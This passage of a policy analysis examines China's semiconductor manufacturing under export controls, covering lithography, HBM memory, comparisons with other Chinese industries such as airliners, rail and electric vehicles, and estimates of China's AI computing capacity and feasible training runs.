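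Estimates of ASML's lost sales suggest how much the bill might restrict. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, and China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales. If that share stayed the same until 2028, ASML would lose about half its Chinese business, though it would presumably keep many sales of older machines.

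*Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's own immersion scanners are not yet ready for production. Of all the machines China is trying to replace, a reliable immersion scanner might increase the supply of AI chips the most in the next few years, because it would let SMIC add 7 nm capacity using a process it already understands.

### The domestic EUV project

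An EUV machine is much harder to copy. ASML's version fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second, and turns each drop into a plasma that gives off light of the right wavelength. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. With 11 reflections, the share that reaches the wafer is

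0.70^11 = 2%

If each mirror reflected 65% of the light, only 0.9% would reach the wafers, and the machine would expose them less than half as fast. Slightly less reflective mirrors can therefore make a machine uneconomic even if its light source works perfectly.

The best public account of China's attempt to build an EUV machine is the Reuters investigation of December 2025, which also described Huawei's coordinating role. It reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, but still had trouble matching the precision of Western optics. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was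 more realistic.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019. China may need less time because it knows the design works and has hired people who helped build it. But ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and lasers from Trumpf, and its best customers helped pay for the research and test the machines. Chinese engineers have to replace these suppliers while they build the machine. Going from one working chip to a running factory would also take many machines that work almost without interruption. Even if the project meets its target, it would probably add little to China's chip output before the early 2030s.

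### Why memory limits finished chips

The number of finished AI chips also depends on the supply of HBM:

finished chips = smaller of (working processors, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

To write each word or part of a word, a language model has to read its parameters from memory, so for one user the maximum speed is

steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per step

A model that has to read 70 gigabytes from memory at each step can run about 69 steps a second on an H200, which reads 4,800 gigabytes a second. On a chip that reads 1,600 gigabytes a second, it can run only about 23, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Operators can serve many users with each read, which makes better use of the memory but does not remove the limit.

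HBM is difficult to make because a manufacturer has to thin eight or more memory chips and line up thousands of connections between them, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work, but if the rate per layer drops to 95%, only 66% of stacks do. The three main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

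Chinese buyers expected the HBM control and stockpiled memory before it took effect. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the main constraint on Huawei once the stockpile ran out. It forecast that CXMT, the memory maker in Hefei, could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only about 250,000 910Cs.

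CXMT was aiming to start volume production of HBM3 in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 2026 chips would use memory of its own design. One version has a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second and another has 4,000. Huawei did not say who would manufacture the memory. If the faster version is available in quantity, Huawei will come close to the H200's bandwidth without a foreign supplier.

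This bottleneck looks easier to remove than the lithography bottleneck. Micron made its HBM3E, the type used in the H200, without EUV machines. CXMT therefore doesn't need those machines, which only ASML makes, to reach that level, although it still needs good equipment for etching, stacking and testing. South Korean and American companies will have moved on to newer generations by then, but a Chinese chip with memory technology several years old is still useful to a buyer who cannot get anything better.

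### Three memory companies from 2016

It is hard to tell how much of China's trouble with advanced chips comes from export controls and how much from the difficulty of making the chips. Comparing three Chinese memory makers founded in 2016 helps to separate the two. All three had generous backing from local governments and entered a business in which China had almost no experience, but Washington treated them differently.

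Fujian Jinhua planned to make ordinary memory chips (DRAM) with technology developed by UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs. In October 2018, as Jinhua prepared to start production, the US government put it on the Entity List. American equipment companies recalled their engineers, UMC stopped its work on the project, and production plans collapsed within months, leaving a plant worth billions of dollars mostly idle. UMC later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, years after the sanctions had halted its plans.

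YMTC, in Wuhan, had six years to develop its flash memory before the US government added it to the Entity List in December 2022. By then it was selling chips with 232 layers, among the most advanced in the world. The listing stopped it from buying the American machines it needed to expand. YMTC cut jobs and delayed a second factory, then replaced some of the machines with Chinese ones. In early 2025 TechInsights found a YMTC chip with about 270 layers, so the company had kept improving its memory.

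CXMT makes DRAM, as Jinhua had planned to. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. The December 2024 rule left CXMT off the Entity List, and the company kept access to many foreign machines. It became the largest Chinese DRAM maker, although the controls on advanced memory still applied to it.

The difference between Jinhua and CXMT is the best evidence here that losing foreign equipment can destroy a company that money alone would have kept going. The comparison is imperfect because Jinhua also lost its technology partner and might have failed anyway. YMTC's survival suggests that timing matters. A company that already has its own technology, working machines and experienced engineers can adapt, but one still learning to run its factory may not be able to.

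YMTC also had an advantage that SMIC lacks. Flash memory makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition, and Chinese toolmakers are fairly strong in both. Logic chips improve mainly by shrinking their transistors, which depends on lithography. YMTC's success is therefore weak evidence that SMIC can do the same.

### How much delay the controls cause

China's older and advanced chips can also be compared, because the same foundries, funds and officials are responsible for both. The foundries have plenty of machines for older chips, and output of those chips is growing, but neither is true for advanced chips. Advanced chips would be harder to make even with open trade, though. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that faced no controls, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because it was too expensive.

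Comparing SMIC's distance from TSMC over time takes out some of this difficulty, because TSMC had to solve the same problems:

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–22 | 3 to 4 years |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025, less dense | more than 5 years |

The dates are for the first known products, and the gap in large-scale production is wider. SMIC kept pace with TSMC down to 7 nm, where immersion machines were still adequate, and fell further behind once TSMC moved to EUV. One would expect this if the machines were the main constraint, though three generations are not much evidence.

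Published estimates of the delay range from 18 months to 15 years. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put Chinese chip designers only 18 months to two years behind. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that month that its chips were one generation behind American ones. Fouquet was talking about manufacturing, Sacks about design and Ren about finished products, so all three could be roughly right. They also had interests to protect. ASML sells older machines to China and benefits if governments believe that banning EUV is enough, while Sacks was arguing for American chip exports.

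None of these estimates isolates the effect of the controls. For that, one has to subtract the gap that would have existed without them:

delay caused by controls = gap with controls − gap without controls

If SMIC would have stayed about four years behind TSMC without the EUV ban, Fouquet's range implies that the ban sets China back roughly 6 to 11 years in the most advanced processes. This estimate is crude, and it does not apply to AI chips at 7 nm, where the controls mainly reduce how many China can make.

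### Whether controls speed up substitution

The case against the controls is that they push Chinese chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment, which is what Beijing wants. Chinese foundries once preferred foreign machines, since a new Chinese machine could ruin expensive wafers and gave them no obvious benefit. The controls made it dangerous to rely only on foreign suppliers. Between 2021 and 2024 the revenue of the toolmakers Naura and AMEC roughly tripled. In December 2025 Reuters reported an unpublished rule requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese equipment when they add capacity, with exceptions for advanced lines where no Chinese machine exists.

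The Trump administration has used a similar argument about finished chips. It says that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and other companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called this a "fantasy". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

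Good evidence shows that Chinese companies change what they buy when they lose suppliers. The same evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that American restraint would have stopped China from building its own chip industry. Beijing set out its ambitions for chips in 2014 and 2015, years before the broad controls. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing restricted them, so Huawei still kept much of its protected market. The administration's argument would be stronger if Chinese companies were free to buy the chips.

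The argument also fails to distinguish controls on chips from controls on the machines that make them. Keeping out Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while keeping out ASML's machines limits how many chips Huawei can sell them, though it also gives Chinese toolmakers customers. A policy meant to slow Huawei would therefore restrict machines more tightly than chips, and the H200 licences combined with the MATCH Act would move American policy in that direction. But critics object to the H200 sales because every chip sold to China also adds to its computing power now.

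Controls with large gaps may help China's toolmakers without stopping its foundries. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, as Chinese companies bought machines while they still could. The foundries kept running on foreign equipment, and worry about losing access to it brought customers to Chinese toolmakers. Chiu argues that American and allied companies speed up the development of China's own lithography machines by continuing to service equipment there. This is plausible, since a toolmaker can test a new machine much more easily in a factory where the other equipment works.

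Export controls can slow China's chip production while speeding up its efforts to replace foreign chipmaking machines. Suppose Chinese foundries with free access to foreign machines would make 100 units of advanced chips a year. Under strict controls, they make 40 a year for eight years while Chinese toolmakers develop replacements, and 100 a year after that. China loses 480 units of output, but it ends up with a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off, which it might never have built if the foreign machines had stayed on sale. Whether the controls succeed depends on how important those years are for AI and on whether the replacements take eight years or twenty.

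While the domestic battery rule protected their market, the Chinese battery makers CATL and BYD could still buy any machine they wanted from Japan or South Korea. SMIC and Huawei also have a protected market, but export controls force them to find substitutes for many of the foreign machines they need.

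## Which earlier Chinese industries are the better comparison

Other Chinese industries have also combined a protected market with limited access to foreign technology, and some did far worse than electric vehicles. People compare chips with electric vehicles because China now leads the world in electric vehicles. In 2010, a forecaster looking for a precedent could as reasonably have chosen petrol cars or airliners, which the government had promoted for decades with little success.

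Statisticians call this mistake selecting on the outcome. Suppose a share *s* of the industries that Beijing supports succeed, and that people remember a success with probability *m* and a failure with probability *n*. Then

share of remembered industries that succeeded = s × m ÷ [s × m + (1 − s) × n]

If half the industries succeed, and people remember 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, then 80% of the examples they remember will be successes. Someone who forecasts from those examples will be far too confident of success.

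### The record of Made in China 2025

The Made in China 2025 plan gives a fairer sample, because officials named its ten sectors before anyone knew the results. An advisory body also published more than 250 specific targets. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) checked the most important of these targets in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They found that China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors, including electric vehicles, power equipment, ships, medicines and spacecraft. It fell short in others, including machine tools, farm machinery, airliners and chips.

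China's chip industry fell far short of the plan's roadmap, which had Chinese suppliers meeting half of the country's demand for chips by 2020. They met only 16.6%. The roadmap had the same goal for chipmaking equipment, where the share was still only 16% in late 2024. But these numbers were projections more than formal targets, and outside analysts thought them unrealistic. The industry also grew fast despite missing them badly, as China's share of world capacity for logic chips at 28 nm and above rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023.

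How often the plan succeeded depends heavily on the test. Blaugher and colleagues compare their results with those of other evaluations, including ones by the South China Morning Post, Bloomberg, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the office of former US senator Marco Rubio:

| Evaluation | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio's office | Global competitiveness, with an emphasis on volume | Leadership or substantial progress in all sectors but one |
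| South China Morning Post | More than 260 official targets | 86% met |
| Blaugher and colleagues | Market share, local sourcing and technology targets | Goals broadly met in about half of the sectors |
| Bloomberg | 13 technologies | China leads in 5 and is competitive in 7 |
| European Union Chamber | Technological self-sufficiency | Leadership in 3 of 10 sectors |

Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, an essay collection for the think tank Institut Montaigne, go further than any of these and call chips the only one of the ten sectors to miss its targets. That is hard to accept, because foreign companies still hold about two-thirds of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools, and the target was for Chinese firms to hold 80%.

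Even a success rate of one-half probably overstates what industrial policy can do for a weak industry, because officials had put some industries on the list that were already likely to succeed. Chinese shipyards were already delivering 36% of the world's tonnage in 2015, and Chinese wind turbine makers had more than 95% of their home market.

Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds that Chinese firms advanced most where an industry needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or was too new to have an established world leader. AI chips and airliners both meet the first two conditions, yet the report lists airliners and cutting-edge chips among China's remaining dependencies. The third condition distinguishes AI chips from electric vehicles much better, because Nvidia and TSMC were already far ahead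 when China began its current push.

### Kennedy's four categories

Kennedy's classification, which labels advanced chips a "disruptive failure", combines two separate questions. One is whether Chinese companies innovate and gain ground on their foreign competitors. The other is whether China's efforts fit into the existing world industry or upset it, through subsidies, new technology or both. This gives four categories:

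| | Chinese firms succeed | Chinese firms fail |
|---|---|---|
| China fits into the world industry | Pharmaceuticals, mobile phones, medical equipment | Airliners, advanced machine tools |
| China disrupts the world industry | Electric vehicles, solar panels, steel | Advanced chips |

China's pharmaceutical industry advanced quickly despite weak patent protection, low drug prices and a history of safety scandals. By 2024, 20 of the 50 companies developing the most innovative drugs were Chinese, up from 5 in 2020. Kennedy gives much of the credit to scientists who had trained and worked in the West, and to Western companies that treated Chinese firms as useful partners. Chinese chipmakers also hired abroad, but the foreign companies and governments they deal with now mostly treat them as a threat.

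A forecast of Chinese computing capacity depends less on disruption than on whether the chips work and how many China can make. Kennedy offers four relevant criteria. China does better when the technical barriers are moderate, when companies can improve in small steps, and when large-scale production lowers costs. It also does better when leading foreign companies share their technology, as in pharmaceuticals, or hesitate to use it, as in electric vehicles, and worse when they guard it.

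These criteria are reasonable, but Kennedy drew them from industries whose results were already known. With so few cases, several explanations can fit equally well. The history of each industry helps show which criteria matter most.

### Petrol cars and high-speed trains

Petrol cars are the most useful comparison for electric vehicles because so many other conditions were the same. The Party proposed making cars a pillar of the economy in 1985, and the government issued car industry policies in 1994 and 2004. The market was growing quickly, manufacturers could learn from every car they built, and foreign companies had to work with Chinese partners. But in 2015, thirty years after the Party's proposal, Chinese firms had only 37% of their home market, according to Kennedy. Their share reached 65% in the first nine months of 2025, after the market had turned to electric cars.

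China's petrol car industry had the scale and fast feedback that people often give as reasons for optimism about chips, but it lacked a way around foreign companies' expertise in engines. Electric motors and batteries made much of that expertise irrelevant. Chipmakers don't yet have a similar way around lithography. Joining and stacking smaller chips lets a designer do more with an older process, but a factory still needs lithography to print every layer.

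Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China’s Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn’t*, explain the failure of petrol cars differently. They compare it with high-speed rail, where China caught up very quickly, and argue that rail succeeded because a powerful agency was in charge. In 2005 the Ministry of Railways took purchasing away from regional railway bureaus, which made it China’s only buyer of high-speed trains. It bought only from joint ventures, and would not pay if the Chinese partner had failed to absorb the technology. Foreign companies competed fiercely for the orders. In the deal with Siemens, the price of a train fell from 350 million yuan to 250 million, and the fee for the technology fell from €390 million to €80 million.

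By 2009, domestic manufacturers had about 85% of the Chinese market, according to Rhodium Group. In 2015 China introduced its own 350 km/h train, built to Chinese standards. The industry has done less well abroad. Blaugher and colleagues report that foreign sales made up 16% of rolling stock sales between 2020 and 2023, against a goal of 40% by 2025.

Chen and Tang conclude that a powerful lead agency is necessary for success. Electric vehicles are strong evidence against this, since they succeeded while ministries argued over them and cities backed outsiders. Even for rail, the ministry's power depended on four foreign manufacturers wanting to sell. The current chip programme looks similar on paper, with a vice premier in charge and Huawei coordinating the suppliers. But even a powerful Chinese buyer can't bargain with ASML for an EUV machine, because ASML is not allowed to sell one to China.

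Another part of the rail programme would be easier to copy. The ministry set technical standards and made three Chinese manufacturers compete to meet them. State-owned data centre operators could do the same with Huawei, Cambricon and other chip designers, but they would have a real choice between suppliers only if SMIC could make more chips than it currently can.

### The C919 airliner

Beijing has wanted its own airliner since the 1970s. Its first attempt, the Y-10, ended after three aircraft. The state-owned company COMAC, founded in 2008, now makes the C919, a single-aisle jet that competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. COMAC delivered the first C919 in December 2022 and a total of 16 by the end of 2024.

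Production has hardly grown since then. COMAC delivered another 16 in 2025, against an original target of 75, and 12 so far in 2026, when China's three big state airlines had expected 33, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026). It missed the 2025 target even after reportedly cutting it to 25 (Chen, *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*). That brings the total to about 44 in four years. Airbus delivered 607 A320-family jets in 2025 alone (Airbus, 2026), or about 51 a month.

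COMAC has plenty of orders for the C919. At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 it announced 210 firm orders, all from Chinese airlines and leasing companies. Building those aircraft at its 2025 rate would take 13 years. The C919s already in service fly regularly. Each made an average of 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 3.7 for the A320, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026).

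The supply of foreign parts is a more serious problem. A 2025 analysis by Rhodium Group, which Kennedy cites, found that foreign suppliers provided 90% of the C919's components, 83% of its power systems and 72% of its avionics (the electronics for navigation and flight control). The engines come from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France. AirInsight's *COMAC C919 ambition meets industrial reality* recounts that the US government suspended export licences for the engines in May 2025 and restored them in July. American controls on the engines again contributed to the shortfall in 2026. China is developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A, but press reports suggest that it won't enter commercial service before 2030.

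Engines are also hard to learn to build, because engineers need thousands of hours of tests and flights to find out how the metal in a turbine blade behaves at high temperature. CSIS's *Industrial Policy Without Illusions* contrasts this with electric cars, which companies sell in huge numbers and quickly learn to improve. A fatal crash could also end the C919 programme, while a carmaker can survive selling some bad cars.

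The C919 shows how little guaranteed buyers can achieve when a few foreign companies control a critical part, but the outlook for chips is probably better than this comparison suggests. Every C919 needs two new engines, so a ban on engine exports can stop production almost at once. A lithography machine that SMIC already owns can keep printing chips for years if the company can get spare parts and service. High-bandwidth memory is more like an engine, because every AI chip needs new stacks of it.

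### Solar panels and rockets

The solar panel industry is a closer match to electric vehicles. China made 40% of the world's solar cells in 2008, according to Rhodium Group. By 2023 it had at least 80% of each stage of the supply chain, from raw silicon to finished panels. Foreign researchers had developed the underlying technology, but Chinese firms kept finding cheaper ways to manufacture it, with help from state loans and local governments that brought suppliers together.

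The solar industry is a good comparison for chips at 28 nm and above, where Chinese companies can get most of the machines and compete on cost, but a much weaker one for AI processors. Solar cells and chips are both made from slices of silicon, but the metal lines that manufacturers print on a solar cell are roughly a thousand times wider than the finest wires in a 7 nm chip, and a cell with small flaws still produces electricity.

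The space programme is a counterexample to Kennedy's criteria. Rockets and satellites are technically difficult, China makes few of them, and the United States has guarded its own technology closely. State-owned companies still met nearly all the space targets in Made in China 2025. They completed the BeiDou satellite navigation system in 2020 and landed a rover on Mars in 2021, though the space station was two years late.

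They could do this partly because the state was the main customer and did not need the cheapest rocket. Blaugher and colleagues note that Chinese launches still cost more than SpaceX's. This is the best argument that Beijing can obtain a strategic technology if it is willing to pay far more than the market price. But China launched 68 rockets in 2024, while its AI companies want millions of chips. High costs and low yields matter much more at that volume, because each wasted wafer uses up time on machines that SMIC can't easily replace.

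### How AI chips score

The table applies Kennedy's criteria to these industries. Kennedy does not discuss trains or solar panels in detail, so those rows are based on the histories above.

| Industry | Technical barrier | Learning from production | Scale | Foreign leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Medium | Fast | Millions a year | Hesitated |
| Solar panels | Medium | Fast | Very large | Lost their early lead |
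| Petrol cars | High for engines | Fast | Millions a year | Kept key technology |
| High-speed trains | High | Moderate | About 270 trains a year | Sold technology |
| Airliners | Very high | Slow | Low thousands a year worldwide | Guard technology |
| AI chips | Very high in manufacturing, lower in design | Fast | Hundreds of thousands a year or more | Guard technology, under government bans |

AI chips resemble electric vehicles in scale and feedback. A foundry gets results from a wafer within a few months, and it can throw away a bad chip without endangering anyone. They are more like airliners on the other two criteria, because experienced engineers at TSMC, ASML and their suppliers know a great deal that nobody has written down, and governments now restrict what those companies may sell.

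A finished chip needs every stage of production, so strength in design cannot make up for weakness in lithography. Chip design resembles the early electric car industry, while lithography resembles jet engines. Adding up the scores would hide this difference by placing chips halfway between cars and aircraft. Scale and feedback also shouldn't be given too much weight, since petrol cars had plenty of both.

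The C919 is therefore a better guide than electric vehicles to whether China can soon match the best foreign AI chips. But no single industry is a good precedent for both the quality of China's chips and the number it can make. A forecast based on the C919 would underestimate how many chips China can make with machines it already owns, because SMIC can improve its yields without buying anything new.

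### Does "disruptive failure" still fit?

Some analysts of Chinese chips would reject Kennedy's label. Ho argues that local governments are building a strong industry through competition, despite the waste. Most countries support only the parts of the chip industry where they are weak. The American chip subsidy law, for example, mainly pays for factories, while Taiwan's programme focuses on design and advanced packaging. By contrast, Chinese cities subsidise everything from materials to finished electronics. Ho says buyers get cheaper parts because several local suppliers compete for their orders.

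Ho and Kennedy disagree less than it seems. Ho's best examples are memory chips, older logic chips and compound semiconductors (made from materials other than plain silicon). Kennedy also recognises China's gains in memory and older chips, and uses the word "failure" for the most advanced ones. Ho mentions progress in advanced logic too, but the argument about local competition is weaker there because so many designers depend on SMIC.

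Duchâtel and colleagues put more weight on central direction. They describe a plan to reproduce BYD's control over much of its own supply chain across a whole national industry, so that design, manufacturing and packaging would work almost as if they belonged to a single firm. Shanghai tried a rule requiring 50% domestic sourcing, and Beijing then extended such requirements nationwide. If this account is right, the government is moving away from the local competition that Ho credits with China's success. A nationwide chip group with guaranteed customers would also face much less pressure to improve than BYD, which had to win over drivers who could buy a Tesla.

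In March 2026 Kennedy wrote that SMIC would be unable to make chips below 7 nm without the most advanced lithography machines. But by then Huawei's phones already used chips made with SMIC's N+3 process, which counts against that claim. Hua Hong is preparing to make 7 nm chips, which suggests that the necessary knowledge is spreading within China. Chinese suppliers are also taking a growing share of the country's AI server market.

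"Failure" is now too harsh a label for China's domestic supply of AI chips. Huawei and its Chinese rivals sell every AI chip they can get made, and Chinese companies use them for real work. But Kennedy's test is whether Chinese firms are gaining ground on foreign competitors. Their larger share of the Chinese market doesn't show that, because the US and Chinese governments have partly closed that market to Nvidia. Stronger evidence would be large orders from foreign customers who could also buy Nvidia's chips, or a shrinking gap in the cost of computing. Until such evidence appears, "failure" still fits China's attempt to match the leaders.

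It may also be too early in 2026 to label an industry a success or failure, since electric vehicles could easily have been labelled a failure in 2020. But more time doesn't always bring success. Chinese petrol cars never caught up the way electric ones did, and the airliner programme has been going for about fifty years. By 2020, China's electric car industry already had good batteries, foreign machinery and several companies able to expand quickly once buyers came. AI chipmakers already have buyers but lack the manufacturing capacity to supply them.

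## What this implies for forecasts of Chinese AI capability

The shortage of manufacturing capacity affects Chinese AI through the amount of computing power that labs end up with. One year's production adds roughly

new computing power = finished chips × speed per chip × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves. The number of finished chips is wafers times working chips per wafer, unless HBM runs out first. The three factors multiply, so modest gaps compound. A country with half as many chips as its rival, each half as fast and 80% as well used, has a fifth of the computing power.

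### What Huawei can make in 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. It reached the Huawei total by working out how much memory the company could get from each source. The usual unit for comparing the results is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950 is worth about 0.5 of these and the older 910C about 0.76, which gives the last column:

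| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents. About 40% of that relies on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Huawei will therefore need much more Chinese memory in 2027 just to keep its output from falling.

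The new chip is slower than the 910C because it contains less silicon. Huawei cut the two processor dies in each package from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably to get better yields from SMIC. TSMC had reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

A rough calculation suggests why memory limits Huawei more than wafers do. About 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the rate implied by the best press reports on SMIC, 57% of them work. That leaves about 80 pieces, enough for 40 chips at two per chip. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would then need about 27,000 wafers, or just over 2,200 a month over a year. Hua Hong alone reportedly plans to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC's newer process may have far more defects, but even at half the yield Huawei would need only about 4,500 wafers a month.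 Other designers can still be short of wafers, because Huawei gets priority at SMIC and makes its phone processors there too.

The memory estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI treated forecasts of CXMT's wafer capacity as year-end figures and allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

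### Speed and utilisation

Nvidia's chips are also much faster. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for how many quadrillion 4-bit operations each chip can do per second. Epoch AI infers the figures for later Ascend chips from Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation.

| Chip | Shipping | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Now | 13.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 |
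| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 2 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | about 4 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | about 8 |

Nvidia's lead over Huawei grows from about 7 times to 17.5 times when Rubin replaces the B300, and the Ascend 960 would bring it back to about 9. The gap could close a little faster. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented an accelerated roadmap in September, with a faster version of the 960.

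Buyers also care about price. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model can answer users.

Utilisation is the least certain factor. Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them, and its next system will link up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Every chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Software also affects performance on Nvidia's hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (words or parts of words) per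 second per chip with one program running the model and 9,228 with another.

Chinese labs are now getting useful work out of Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek released its V4 models, Huawei announced that all of its Ascend systems of linked chips supported them, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Live traffic is better evidence than a compatibility announcement because real users depend on it. But Flash is easier to serve than Pro (in V4, Flash had 284 billion parameters and Pro had 1.6 trillion), and serving a model is easier than training one.

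### China's share of the world's computing power

Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's is less than 4% of that. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, which puts their total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

China has more computing power than this suggests, because its companies also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The official count of 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if it measures 16-bit arithmetic. On the same basis, the government's 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops is about 10 million H100-equivalents,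 less than half of what Nvidia will ship this year.

Smuggling has probably continued since then. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to over a million H100s.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In October 2026 ServerNews relayed a South China Morning Post report that this would give them the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year, so Washington's November rule on overseas data centres threatens more computing power than Huawei can replace quickly. Legal imports could make up some of the loss. The 879,000 chips that American officials had approved for China by May would roughly match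 Huawei's 2026 output if they were all H200s and Beijing let them in.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in computing power at nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. These ratios give China 10% to 12% of the two countries' combined computing power, and a little less of the world's. China has room for many more AI chips than it can get, because the gap in buildings and electricity is much smaller. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, for all uses.

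### One large training run is within reach

National totals matter less for a single model, because a lab can train one with a small part of a country's chips. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that each do 800 trillion operations a second, about the speed of an Ascend 910C, and achieves 35% utilisation:

100,000 × 800 trillion × 0.35 = 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^19) = 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

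A training run of 10^26 operations is comparable to what many leading models need. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some used considerably less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. But the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement is only about most of the models.

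China already has a site of about this size. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's buildings in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, can use, and sales data to estimate which chips fill them. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips are in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, those would also complete the run in about 41 days. Across their 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take 24 to 93 days.

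Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The calculation also assumes that a single lab can use the whole site as one machine without interruption, but the chips are spread over several buildings and probably serve many customers. Nobody outside Huawei knows what utilisation they achieve on a job this big.

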